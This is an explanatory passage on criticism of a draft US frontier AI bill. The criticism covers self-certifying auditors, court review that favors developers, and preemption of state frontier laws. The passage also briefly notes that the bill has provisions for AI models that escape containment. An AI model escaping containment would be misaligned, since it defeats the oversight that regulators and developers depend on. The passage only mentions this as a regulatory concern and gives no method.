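Companies give draft legislation to Congress as well as to state legislatures. On October 16, Politico published a draft frontier AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) criticizes three parts of the bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

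The first is the draft's audit system, which would require outside evaluators to assess developers but let those evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

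Court review is a standard protection against capture because it lets outsiders challenge an agency that has favored an industry. In this draft, it would mostly have protected the industry from the agency, because a developer could have released a model while the department, which would have known less about the model, tried to prove in court that it was dangerous.

Finally, the draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have overridden the three laws, but it did not include the restriction on suspensions. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of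 the other criticisms. Hashim also acknowledges that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good rules on companies' security and provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research.

The draft is not evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because no law has changed. It does show why a federal law needs at least as much technical scrutiny as a state law. The draft would have given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. With the state laws gone as well, only another act of Congress could have corrected a mistake.
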